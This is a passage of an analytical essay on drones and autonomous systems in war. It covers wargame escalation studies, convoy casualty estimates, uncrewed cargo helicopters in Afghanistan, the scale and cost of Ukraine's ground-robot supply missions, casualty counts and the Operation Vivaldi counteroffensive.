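Lin-Greenberg's teams planned a single response to a prepared scenario, so nobody played Katunia and chose its next move. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which both sides could react. In the game's scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had autonomous weapons.

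An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, recounts the moves. A Chinese AI system ordered one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then decided China had gone too far, and they sank a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, killing more people, and the fleets withdrew. The American players said if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

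The RAND game supports Lin-Greenberg's view that deaths matter more than machines. Its lead author, Yuna Huh Wong, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". But the game also suggests that restraint over uncrewed losses has a limit. The allies lost an uncrewed cargo ship and several uncrewed aircraft, and these losses added up until the allies killed a submarine crew.

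RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. On the foundation's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important, and people deliberately chose to sink the submarine. RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. The allies operated roughly this way, which left China to set the pace. RAND did not run a matching game without autonomous weapons, so we cannot tell whether the same players would have escalated anyway.

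*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, Holliday and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day game that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held in November 2025. Former officials and other specialists played a crisis over Taiwan in which the United States had large numbers of long-range underwater drones. A Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard ship, and then something, apparently a torpedo or an underwater drone, sank the frigate. The players representing China assumed the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and attacked bases in Taiwan. In the next turn, Chinese and American forces fought heavily. The game ended with the conflict still escalating and "no end in sight".

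The wargame's organisers thought it an advantage that the drones' owner was hard to identify, because this could limit escalation in a crisis. The frigate's sinking suggests the opposite, since China's players could not be sure who had done it and acted on their suspicions. They also destroyed American drones with little fear of the consequences, as Lin-Greenberg's survey would suggest. Near the northern end of the Taiwan Strait, the American side relied mainly on underwater drones because it would not risk its few crewed submarines. The drones let it keep fighting in an area it might otherwise have left to China. A drone manufacturer helped fund the game but did not help write the report.

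Other recent games have focused on whether people or AI make the decisions. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a US–China game run by Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, in which every group insisted that a person approve each shot by an AI-controlled naval defence system. In the scripted scenario, the system then malfunctioned and killed Americans, which brought the two countries close to war. The players' caution is evidence of how officials might behave, but because the malfunction was scripted, the game cannot show how often real ones would occur. In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on the players' strategies.

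Most of these players were American, and they may be wrong about how China would act. The games also covered only the start of a conflict. Players did not have to keep an army supplied through a second winter, replace a year's losses or sign a peace agreement. The games are therefore much better evidence about how a crisis might turn into a war than about how long the war would last.

### When small incidents add up

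If each incident has a probability p of starting a war, and the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one of n incidents does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 2 per cent chance of starting a war. The yearly chance of war is 18 per cent. If drones make each incident a tenth as dangerous but ten times as common, the chance is still 18 per cent. With 50 drone incidents a year instead of 100, it would be 10 per cent, and with 200 it would be 33 per cent. Drones reduce the danger only if the number of incidents grows by a smaller factor than the risk of each one falls, and nobody has reliable estimates of either factor.

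The incidents are unlikely to be independent, because two governments may get used to losing drones and work out informal rules that would make later incidents safer. The think tank CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested formal rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft in a game about a crisis in the South China Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that participants thought the United States should adopt such rules even if China refused. But CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) warns that either side might set the rules aside in a serious crisis, because uncrewed systems offer a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to act with less at stake. A half-rung lets a government stop before it risks lives, but it also makes it easier to start escalating.

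Repeated losses could instead make each new incident more dangerous. Lin-Greenberg accepts that they might provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones to spare. One of his drone teams threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again, and planned to send fighter jets to escort future drones. The game ended before a second shootdown, which would have tested that threat and might have killed a pilot.

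Something similar happened in February 2018, when an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and sent jets to bomb the base that had controlled it, and Syrian air defences shot down one of the jets, an F-16. The crew survived, but Alnajar notes that Israel reportedly went on to destroy more than half of Syria's air defences. The drone flight had led to all this within hours, though the exchange stopped short of war.

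## Supply by machine: records from Afghanistan and Ukraine

Nobody in these wargames had to keep soldiers supplied for months, but armies have used machines for that work in two recent wars. In Afghanistan, a few uncrewed helicopters did a small part of it, and in Ukraine, ground robots now make about a thousand supply and evacuation runs a day.

### What convoys cost in lives

Roadside bombs made driving supplies to a base one of the more dangerous routine jobs in the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The US Army counted just over 3,000 soldiers and civilians killed or wounded in resupply convoys between 2003 and 2007, more than nine in ten of them in Iraq. *Sustain the Mission Project* (Eady, Siegel and colleagues, 2009), a study for the Army, estimated that in 2007 there was one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan and one for every 38.5 in Iraq.

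The Army did not record how many convoys it ran, so Eady and colleagues estimated the number from its fuel purchases. A typical convoy of 16 supply trucks could carry 97,818 gallons, and the fuel the Army bought in Afghanistan that year would have filled 897 such convoys. Fuel made up about half of the average convoy's load, so they attributed half of the year's 75 resupply casualties, or about 38, to those 897 convoys.

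The estimate of one casualty for every 24 convoys in Afghanistan assumes that every convoy was full, but some were not. If they ran half full on average, there were twice as many convoys, and the figure becomes one casualty for every 48. The estimate also does not mean that one convoy in 24 suffered casualties, because one bomb could wound several people. Measured by fuel, which avoids assuming how full the convoys were, there was one casualty for every 2.3 million gallons in Afghanistan and one for every 3.8 million in Iraq.

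Eady and colleagues attribute about 10 to 12 per cent of all Army casualties to resupply. In 2013 Katherine Hammack, an assistant secretary of the Army, put the share in Afghanistan at about 20 per cent and said that one convoy in 46 suffered a casualty (*Army Sees Smart Energy as Mission Critical*, 2013). Her convoy figure covers convoys in general, so it is not evidence that fuel convoys had become safer since 2007.

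An army can reduce these losses by needing fewer convoys. Eady and colleagues calculated that if 20 brigades used a fifth less fuel for five years, they would avoid about 70 casualties. An army can also put fewer people in each convoy, for example by using driverless trucks. The study's standard convoy had 16 fuel trucks, each with a gunner, and four escort vehicles carrying four soldiers each. Assuming one driver per truck, that makes 48 people, and automating the driving would remove only 16 of them.

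### An uncrewed helicopter in Helmand

The Marine Corps tried to move some loads by air instead of by road. On 17 December 2011, an uncrewed K-MAX, a cargo helicopter adapted from a civilian model, carried about 1,600 kilograms of food and supplies to a small outpost, according to *Unmanned helicopter makes first delivery for Marines in Afghanistan* (Boling, 2011).

By the following May two K-MAXs had flown 485 sorties, all at night. *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system ‘reliable’*, from the US Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), reports that they were fully ready to fly 90 per cent of the time and could work in weather that grounded other helicopters. They needed less than two hours of maintenance for each hour in the air. But a pilot still had to climb into the cockpit to start the helicopter and shut it down.

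The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2014), put the total at more than 4.5 million pounds (about 2,040 tonnes) of cargo in nearly three years, or some two tonnes a day. Eady and colleagues modelled a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers that needed roughly 22 tonnes of fuel and 32 tonnes of drinking water a day. The helicopters could have delivered about 4 per cent of that amount.

The number of casualties avoided was probably small too. At the 2007 Afghan rate of about one casualty for every 7,300 tonnes of fuel moved by truck, moving the K-MAX's cargo by road would have caused about 0.3 casualties. The true number may have been several times higher, though still only a handful of people, because the helicopters served outposts in Helmand, one of the most heavily mined provinces, and convoys to small outposts carry less for each person at risk.

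One of the helicopters crashed in June 2013 while carrying rations. *Why pilots couldn't stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing* (Lamoth, 2014) reports that the operators expected a headwind but the helicopter met a tailwind. The 900-kilogram load began to swing beneath it, and the swinging grew until the helicopter hit the ground. The helicopter was worth $11.1 million, and nobody was hurt in the crash.

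The K-MAX had been flying to a set location without a pilot's input, a Marine spokesman said in KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013). But its safety still depended on people at both ends of the flight. According to UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan*, the investigators found that its programming could not cope with the swinging load and that it "required human intervention". They also found that the operators had stepped in too late and that people near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report.

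### How supplies reach the Ukrainian front

The Taliban had no air force and few weapons that could hit a helicopter at night. In Ukraine, both armies watch the roads with reconnaissance drones and attack whatever moves with small drones carrying explosives.

*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies move forward in stages. Large trucks bring them to distribution points in the rear, then pickups take over, followed by all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally soldiers on foot. Moving a two-tonne truckload forward might take two pickups, then seven all-terrain vehicles carrying 300 kilograms each, then 80 soldiers carrying 25 kilograms each. These trips also create patterns that Russian reconnaissance can spot.

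Drones have tightened the limit on supply by making deliveries harder and raising demand. Small explosive drones have in effect barred ordinary vehicles from supply runs near the front, Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Units have to scatter and dig in to survive, so they need more batteries, jamming equipment and building materials, delivered to more places. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

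Other drones have eased the limit. Heavy aerial drones now bring in almost all the food, water and ammunition at some of the most forward positions. One of these drones might carry 15 kilograms, so two flights a day could feed and water four soldiers who each need 5.5 kilograms of supplies a day. Timber for a shelter or a large stock of ammunition would take far more flights. Ground robots carry the heavier loads over the last mile, from the last point that trucks can reach to the forward positions.

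Ground robots are slow. In March 2026 Ukrainian commanders near the city of Pokrovsk sent a robot called a Bizon to fetch a wounded soldier along a route they thought too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The round trip, about 12 kilometres each way, took 12 hours, an average of 2 kilometres an hour. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact with its operators, but the soldier survived. On a safe road, a pickup carrying a tonne of supplies could drive 12 kilometres in about 20 minutes. The robot restored much less carrying capacity along that route than mines and drones had taken away.

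Robots have therefore done little so far to extend the distance over which an army can be supplied, the limit that mattered to Napoleon and Rommel. Trucks still carry supplies most of the way, and robots partly replace them on the stretch that trucks can no longer cover. There are a few signs of more ambitious uses. In August 2024 Ukrainian commandos crossed the Black Sea to raid the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, and in July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot there instead. But an advance by thousands of robots would need a great deal of resupply, unlike a raid by one.

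### Counting the missions

Ukraine's defence ministry counts the supply and evacuation missions that its ground robots complete. The figures for January to August 2026 come from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, and October's comes from Farrell. November's figure and the eleven-month total, 203,019, come from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast—and 203,000 Missions Prove It*. September's figure, about 28,500, is that total minus the other months. The last column gives the ministry's count of Russian ground robots that Ukrainian drone units hit.

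| Month of 2026 | Ukrainian supply and evacuation missions | Russian ground robots hit |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 460 |
| February | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 16,664 | 370 |
| July | 19,940 | 456 |
| August | 25,143 (later 25,136) | 511 |
| September | about 28,500 | 498 |
| October | 31,398 | 466 |
| November | 31,769 | 258 (to the 23rd) |

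By November, Ukrainian robots were completing a mission every 82 seconds. The rate had more than quadrupled since January, although it barely rose between October and November. Muddy ground, heavier losses or a lack of robots could explain the slowdown in growth.

The growth partly reflects success, because the government has bought many more robots and almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a unit to run them. It also partly reflects more dangerous roads, since a brigade that could still use pickups would need fewer robots. Some of it may come from better record-keeping. Units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend the points on equipment, so they have good reason to report every run and perhaps to split one load into two runs. Specialists from Brave1, a government technology programme, check the records.

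Even a thousand missions a day move only a modest amount of supplies. The defence ministry says some of its robots can carry roughly 200 to 300 kilograms under fire (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy*, 2026). If every mission in November had carried that much, the robots would have moved 210 to 320 tonnes a day, or 21 to 32 ten-tonne truckloads. That would cover food and water for 39,000 to 58,000 soldiers at 5.5 kilograms each per day, with nothing left for ammunition. The true amount is probably lower because the mission count includes evacuations, though some robots can carry more.

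Individual units report relying on robots much more than these totals suggest. Bidochko reports that robots in the 3rd Assault Brigade delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes in January 2026. At 200 to 300 kilograms a run, 300 tonnes would take 1,000 to 1,500 missions, or 13 to 20 per cent of the missions Ukraine recorded that month. Either the brigade made a large share of the country's robot deliveries, or its robots carried unusually heavy loads.

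In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90 per cent of deliveries. A battalion commander told the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske that robots carried about 80 per cent of the Third Army Corps' front-line supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). These figures cover only the last part of the journey, and they come from units that adopted robots early and enthusiastically, so they cannot be generalised to the whole army.

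The National Guard, another part of Ukraine's forces, had delivered almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo and evacuated 499 people, some of them dead, by November 2026, according to *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026), from the state news agency Ukrinform. The tonnage includes deliveries by both ground robots and aerial drones.

### Losses on both sides

Ukraine's monthly counts cover only completed missions, so we cannot tell from them how many robots failed to arrive. Ukraine also does not seem to have published a national figure for its robot losses. Bidochko writes that mines, drones, gunfire, broken communications and rough ground frequently destroy the robots. In one rescue, six robots were lost trying to reach a Ukrainian soldier whom Russian forces had trapped for 33 days. The seventh travelled 64 kilometres and brought him back alive.

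If robots across Ukraine survived only three or four missions, as those near Kupiansk now do, November's missions would have used up between 7,900 and 10,600 of them. Ukraine ordered 25,000 in the first half of 2026 and was aiming for 50,000 over the year, according to Griessel (2026), in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*. That is about 4,200 a month. At that rate, Ukraine could keep up November's pace without shrinking the fleet only if each robot completed seven or eight missions on average. The national average is therefore probably higher than the Kupiansk figure, unless Ukraine has been running down the fleet it built earlier.

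Russia also supplies its troops with ground robots, and Ukraine targets them. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed that Ukrainian drone units had destroyed or disabled 4,073 of them in 2026 by 23 November (Ukrinform, *Підрозділи безпілотних систем цьогоріч уразили понад 4000 російських НРК*, 2026). But Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally on the same date was only 3,213 since 2022.

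The ministry's count is higher than the General Staff's, though it should be lower because it covers less than eleven months and only hits by drones. The General Staff may leave out robots that Russia could repair, and the ministry may have counted some robots twice if Russia repaired them and sent them out again. The ministry says it has video of every hit, so its figure may be fairly accurate for hits but not for robots destroyed.

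Either figure is high enough to show that interdiction, meaning attacks on an enemy's supply routes and transport, works against robots too. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence argues in *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) that Russia must make up for each loss with other resources and people. Russia can send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs instead, so losing robots may eventually get soldiers killed. The harm to Russia depends on how many robots get through, which Russia does not publish.

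### What a delivery costs

Suppose a robot costs C dollars and carries P kilograms, and on each run there is a probability q that the enemy destroys it before it delivers. The average number of deliveries it makes is

(1 − q) ÷ q

and the cost per kilogram delivered is

C × q ÷ (P × (1 − q))

If the robot costs $15,000, carries 200 kilograms and has a 20 per cent chance of being lost on each trip, it makes four deliveries on average, at about $19 per kilogram. The price is an assumption. The two loads in the table are the lowest and highest in the defence ministry's range.

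| Chance of loss per run | Average deliveries | Cost per kg, 200 kg load | Cost per kg, 300 kg load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | $3.95 | $2.63 |
| 10% | 9 | $8.33 | $5.56 |
| 20% | 4 | $18.75 | $12.50 |
| 25% | 3 | $25.00 | $16.67 |
| 50% | 1 | $75.00 | $50.00 |

The shorter lifespan of the robots near Kupiansk implies that their loss rate rose from 6–8 per cent a run to 20–25 per cent. With 200-kilogram loads, the delivery cost per kilogram would have risen from $5–6 to $19–25. Delivering food and water to the 120-soldier company described at the beginning would then cost $12,400–16,500 a day, including at least $75 for each soldier's four litres of water.

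The formula leaves out the operators' pay, repairs and the lost cargo. At a 20 per cent loss rate, an army has to send five loads for every four that arrive. But the enemy will destroy some robots on the way back, after they have delivered. If half of the losses happen then, the average rises to 4.5 deliveries and the cost falls to $16.67 per kilogram. For comparison, the K-MAX crash cost about $5.40 for each kilogram the helicopters delivered over their whole deployment, not counting fuel, crews or maintenance.

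Loss rates also vary enormously between routes. If each robot had a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed, six would be lost in a row only once in about 15,600 attempts. The route to the trapped soldier was evidently far deadlier, and an army that tried to supply a whole company along it would soon run out of robots.

Without a robot, soldiers often have to carry supplies on foot, and it could take eight of them to carry 200 kilograms. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being killed or injured on the trip, the delivery would cause 0.08 casualties on average. The robot's delivery costs $3,750, so the army would spend about $47,000 for each casualty it avoided. Most governments would gladly pay that if they had enough robots.

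### Who steers, loads and repairs

Ukraine's robots need a lot of human help. UNITED24 Media describes the supply and evacuation machines as remotely operated, and the national counts do not show how many drove any part of their route alone. At least one has driven itself, along a route that soldiers had scanned. The K-MAX needed less human help in 2011 than most of these robots do. An aircraft can fly straight to a set of coordinates, while a ground robot has to get around craters, mud and wrecked vehicles that may not have been there the day before.

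Even the armed machines depend on operators. The Droid TW 12.7, the model that spent 45 days at the intersection, uses AI to help with targeting, but a person drives it from a tablet. Remote driving requires a radio or satellite link, and if the link fails, the operator may lose the robot. In its 2026 offensive, Operation Vivaldi, Ukraine directed many of the uncrewed systems through the American satellite network Starshield, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes.

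Soldiers also have to load the robots, unload them and keep them running. Griessel reports that Ukraine has about 550 models from 270 manufacturers. A Ukrainian officer, Ivan Halenko, complained that they have different motors, power connectors and even nuts and bolts. Mechanics often cannot use parts from a wrecked robot to fix another, so a brigade needs more spares and training than it would with a few standard models.

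Suppose a robot carries 200 kilograms on a six-hour supply run, with two people to steer in turns and a third to load and repair it. The run takes 18 person-hours of work. Eight soldiers carrying the same load on foot for six hours would need 48. The robot saves more than half the labour, but the greater benefit is that the three people who run it can usually work several kilometres from the worst of the danger.

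In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 per cent of robot tasks involve supply or evacuation and only 2 per cent involve combat, according to Bidochko. Trenches, rubble and buildings can stop a robot, and infantry do many things at the front that no current machine can. Two-person Ukrainian teams still search buildings on foot while Russian drones track them, according to EconoTimes. As long as soldiers hold the front, they will need food, water and evacuation when wounded, and most of what the robots carry will be for them.

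## Have drone-heavy wars lasted longer or spread wider?

In 2020 drones helped Azerbaijan win a war in 44 days. Both armies in Ukraine have far more of them, but by December 2026 the fighting there had lasted longer than the First World War. The table compares five conflicts in which drones played a large part. Its last column gives the best explanation, other than drones, for how long each conflict lasted.

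| Conflict | Length | Human losses | Who had drones | Spread | Rival explanation of its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | 44 days | About 6,700 soldiers killed | Mainly Azerbaijan | Very little | Azerbaijan was much stronger, and Russia brokered a ceasefire |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Four years and nine months so far | Roughly 500,000 to 900,000 soldiers killed | Both sides | Strikes across Russia, drones in NATO airspace, North Korean troops | Defence is strong, and the two sides' demands conflict |
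| Sudan, since 2023 | More than three years | Tens of thousands killed, possibly 150,000 or more | Both sides, from foreign suppliers | Six outside states involved | Foreign backing, and two armies that each fear destruction |
| American strikes in Pakistan, 2004–2018 | 14 years | Roughly 2,500 to 4,000 people killed | The United States | Part of a campaign in several countries | The war next door in Afghanistan |
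| American strikes in Yemen, mostly 2009–2020 | 11 years | More than 1,000 people killed | The United States | Part of the same campaign | A weak state and a civil war |

### Ukraine's stalemate

Russia controls about a fifth of Ukraine. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* found that the main Russian and Ukrainian offensives of early 2026 advanced between 50 and 90 metres a day, about the pace of the Battle of the Somme. In the first phases of the 2022 invasion, armies moved roughly 3,000 to more than 7,000 metres a day. In June 2026 Russian forces were still more than 20 kilometres from the city of Sloviansk, a distance that would take them over seven months to cover at 90 metres a day.

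Russia's advance has since slowed. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 8, 2026* (2026), Russia gained about 2,400 square kilometres in six months of 2025 but lost a net 195 between March and September 2026. If the count includes places that Russian soldiers had infiltrated but not secured, Russia gained 361.

Drones did not create this stalemate by themselves. The front had largely stopped moving by the end of 2022, and in the summer of 2023 mines, trenches and artillery did much to stop a large Ukrainian counteroffensive. Neither side was then using small explosive drones in anything like today's numbers. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launched 301,000 of them in June 2026 and that Ukraine launched about 50% more than Russia. These drones now make it extremely dangerous to move within 20 to 40 kilometres of the front,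 so they have probably made the stalemate harder to break.

The two sides' demands also leave little room for a settlement. Ukraine has offered a ceasefire along the current front line. Russia wants the parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions it has failed to capture, reports Culverwell (2026) in *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*. Talks in Abu Dhabi in November ended without a breakthrough, and by 4 December there was no date for another round, according to Fenbert (2026) in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*. The negotiators agreed in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners each. But the Russians said they had no mandate even to discuss halting strikes on Ukraine's energy grid, write Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026) in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*.

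### Counting the dead

The best evidence on Russian deaths comes from records that hackers stole from Russia's state statistics agency. In Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026), journalists checked these against court rulings, inheritance records and their own list of names, and found at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September 2026. They put the true total at around 700,000, because many deaths have not yet been registered. The share of late registrations has grown sharply since 2024, according to Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026), which covers the same research. CSIS's estimate of 400,000 to 450,000 deaths by June is therefore probably too low.

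Ukraine's losses are less certain. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that about 50,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died on the battlefield and some 400,000 had been wounded, according to *Украина потеряла около 50 тысяч солдат на поле боя* (2026), from the Ukrainian television channel 24 Канал. CSIS estimates 125,000 to 150,000 deaths. *Зеленський стверджує, що сили РФ втратили вбитими приблизно 700 тисяч осіб*, from Радіо Свобода, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, cites a BBC figure of 200,000 and a volunteer project, UALosses, that lists almost 100,000 killed and nearly as many missing. The total depends most on how many of the missing are dead. Meduza's *Russia's military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) notes that CSIS's previous estimate, of 100,000 to 140,000, was plausible only if about half of the missing were still alive.

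Russia has lost far more soldiers than Ukraine, but from a much larger population. If 700,000 Russians have died, that is 0.48 per cent of a population of 146 million. If 200,000 Ukrainians have died, that is 0.49 per cent of a pre-war population of about 41 million. At CSIS's upper figure of 150,000 deaths, Ukraine's share would be 0.37 per cent.

### Heavy losses without a settlement

Russia's losses are strong evidence that even very heavy casualties don't force every government to make peace. Even on CSIS's lower estimate, more than nine times as many Russian soldiers have died in Ukraine as in all Soviet and Russian wars between 1945 and 2022. President Vladimir Putin has not reduced his demands to match what his army can capture.

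Russia's casualties may still have had some effect. Fear of the public's reaction has apparently affected how Putin finds soldiers, though not whether he fights. In September 2022 he called up 300,000 reservists, and hundreds of thousands of men left the country. Since then Russia has relied mainly on volunteers, whom it attracts with very large payments. Putin may also not know how badly the war is going. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in December 2026 that Putin was getting a much rosier account than American intelligence supported. Ratcliffe thought Putin might consider diplomacy if the winter offensive failed.

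Russia is having more trouble replacing its losses. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s War of Self-Destruction* (2026) reports a significant decline in the rate of replacement. CSIS estimates losses of 30,000 to 34,000 a month in 2026, against about 27,000 recruits, which leaves a shortfall of 36,000 to 84,000 a year. In 2025 Putin said that Russia had more than 700,000 soldiers at the front, so the force would shrink by 5 to 12 per cent a year if none of the wounded returned. Many do return, so the real decline is probably slower, and Russia could keep fighting for a long time.

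Ukraine relies on conscription, drafting men from the age of 25, and offers bonuses to younger volunteers. It struggles to keep the soldiers it has. In January 2026 its defence minister said about 200,000 were absent without leave. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 2, 2026* (2026) quotes Ukraine's new commander-in-chief as saying the country must prepare for a "protracted war".

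### Do drones let Ukraine fight with fewer soldiers?

CSIS estimates that for much of the war Russia suffered two or three casualties for each Ukrainian one, and that the ratio rose to nearly eight to one in the first half of 2026. It attributes much of the change to Ukrainian drones. By some estimates, drones cause over 90 per cent of Russian casualties.

The new ratio roughly follows from CSIS's totals. Between December 2025 and June 2026, its estimate of Russian casualties rose from 1.2 million to 1.4 million, while its estimate of Ukrainian casualties rose by 25,000, a ratio of eight to one. If these estimates are right, Ukraine's monthly casualties fell from about 12,000 over the first four years to about 4,000.

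But these are small changes in very uncertain totals. If Ukraine had suffered 50,000 casualties in those six months, the ratio would be four to one. CSIS also raised its lower estimate of Ukrainian deaths by 25,000, as much as it added for dead, wounded and missing combined, so some of the change must be a revision of its earlier figures.

Drones are also not the only explanation. Russia kept sending small groups of poorly trained infantry across open ground. Early in 2026 SpaceX restricted Russian forces' access to its Starlink satellite network, which made them harder for their commanders to control. Even so, drones have very probably reduced the number of soldiers Ukraine needs near the front. Drones may therefore have lengthened the war by saving Ukraine from defeat, as the attackers' supply problems saved Russia in 1812 and the Soviet Union in 1941.

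Drones have saved Ukrainian soldiers largely by killing Russian ones. Gartzke expects battles between machines to settle little because neither side loses many people. The war in Ukraine has also been indecisive, but it differs from that case because human losses have been enormous.

### Operation Vivaldi

Machines might shorten the war if they could take ground as well as defend it. Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive by Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, is the best test so far of whether they can. Between March and October 2026, the corps pushed Russian forces away from the town of Lyman and back across the Zherebets River. *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) reports that the operation undid 18 months of Russian gains.

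Robots did some of the most dangerous work. In July a heavy drone flew a ground robot into action, apparently the first air assault made entirely by robots. The corps' strike-robot unit, NC13, held the intersection for 45 days in 2025. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that destroying a dugout and the infantry inside would take up to eight soldiers, and that his unit had sent two robots carrying explosives instead. In nine months the unit carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations, and 103 sabotage missions in the Russian rear.

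The unit advertises "6,000 lives saved", but Zinkevych explained that this is the number of soldiers it would otherwise have sent. Most of them would presumably have survived. If one in ten had died, the robots would have saved 600 lives. Even as a count of soldiers replaced, 6,000 may be too high, because the unit reports more than 400 strikes, and 400 strikes at eight soldiers each would account for only 3,200 soldiers.

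Accounts differ on how much ground Vivaldi regained.

| Account | Ground regained |
|---|---|
| Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s Vivaldi operation cleared 85 square kilometers near Lyman* | 85 km² |
| Axe, in November | About 88 km² |
| UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi Is Back for Season 2* | 125 km² |
| Tucha, in October | 176 km² |

Some of the difference may come from counting places neither army had fully controlled. Even the largest figure is only 0.25 per cent of the 75,000 square kilometres Russia has taken since 2022. At that pace, Ukraine would need about 250 years to recover the rest.

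Soldiers still had to take and hold the ground. Axe's *Armored assaults aren't dead* (2026) describes robots clearing mines and blowing up bunkers before infantry rode forward in armoured trucks. Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of independent analysts, also describes armoured vehicles bringing infantry closer to Russian positions in its *Dispatch Aug 24–27 2026* (2026). A soldier who took part told Mukhina that the hardest task was dislodging dug-in Russians, who could see an assault group crossing open ground and fire on it from a distance. Robots are poorly suited to holding what they capture because, according to Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields*, most last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them.

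The armoured trucks could get through because Ukraine had already suppressed the Russian drones. The Institute for the Study of War noted that vehicles reached heavy fortifications without coming under drone attack (Zoria, 2026, *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia’s drones out of the fight*). Elsewhere, Russian drones have inflicted heavy losses on Ukrainian armour (Hill, *Ukraine Update*). Ukrainian intelligence also helped by locating Russian command posts, which the corps then struck to cause panic (Zoria, 2026, *Vivaldi’s secret weapon was the targeting, not the robots*).

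Flying drones, intelligence and infantry therefore seem to have been at least as important as ground robots, although nobody can say whether the attack would have worked without the robots. The attack was also deliberately slow, with the corps advancing a kilometre at a time under drone and air cover (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine’s 3rd Army Corps took the lessons of the failed 2023 counteroffensive*). Robots may have made attacking less deadly for the attacker, but they have not made attacks fast enough to end the war.

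### Strikes deep inside Russia

Long-range drones have extended the Russia-Ukraine war much further than either army could. A drone on a one-way mission needs no fuel for the return trip and no troops to hold a road behind it. Jomini of the West (2026) reports in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* that by late November 2026 Ukrainian drones were hitting oil plants more than 1,100 kilometres from the border. CSIS lists Ukrainka Air Base, over 6,000 kilometres from Kyiv, among the targets Ukraine has struck.

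Refineries are a favourite target because they fuel both the army and the economy. Hill (2026), in *Ukraine Update*, counts 29 strikes on oil and gas targets in November and 20 in October, when Ukraine paused such attacks for two weeks at President Trump's request. At the start of November, 90 per cent of Russian filling stations had fuel, but by the end of the month only 46 per cent were free of shortages. Russia still had enough diesel, which matters more to the army, so the shortages have affected motorists before the army.

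Putin acknowledged the rising cost of these strikes in late November and promised retaliation. That week Russia launched 917 long-range drones at Ukraine, the fewest in 14 weeks, but it attacked Kyiv every day the following week. Retaliation is hard to distinguish from the existing bombing campaign, because Russia has been attacking Ukraine's power grid since October 2022, long before Ukraine could do much damage to Russian refineries. Ratcliffe thinks the Ukrainian strikes may instead push Putin to negotiate.

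Ukraine's attack on 1 June 2025 seemed the most likely to provoke a drastic response. Ukrainian agents used 117 small drones, smuggled into Russia in trucks, to attack bombers at several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought about 20 had been hit and perhaps ten destroyed. Some of these bombers can carry nuclear warheads, and Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in 2024, lists a massive drone attack across the border among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

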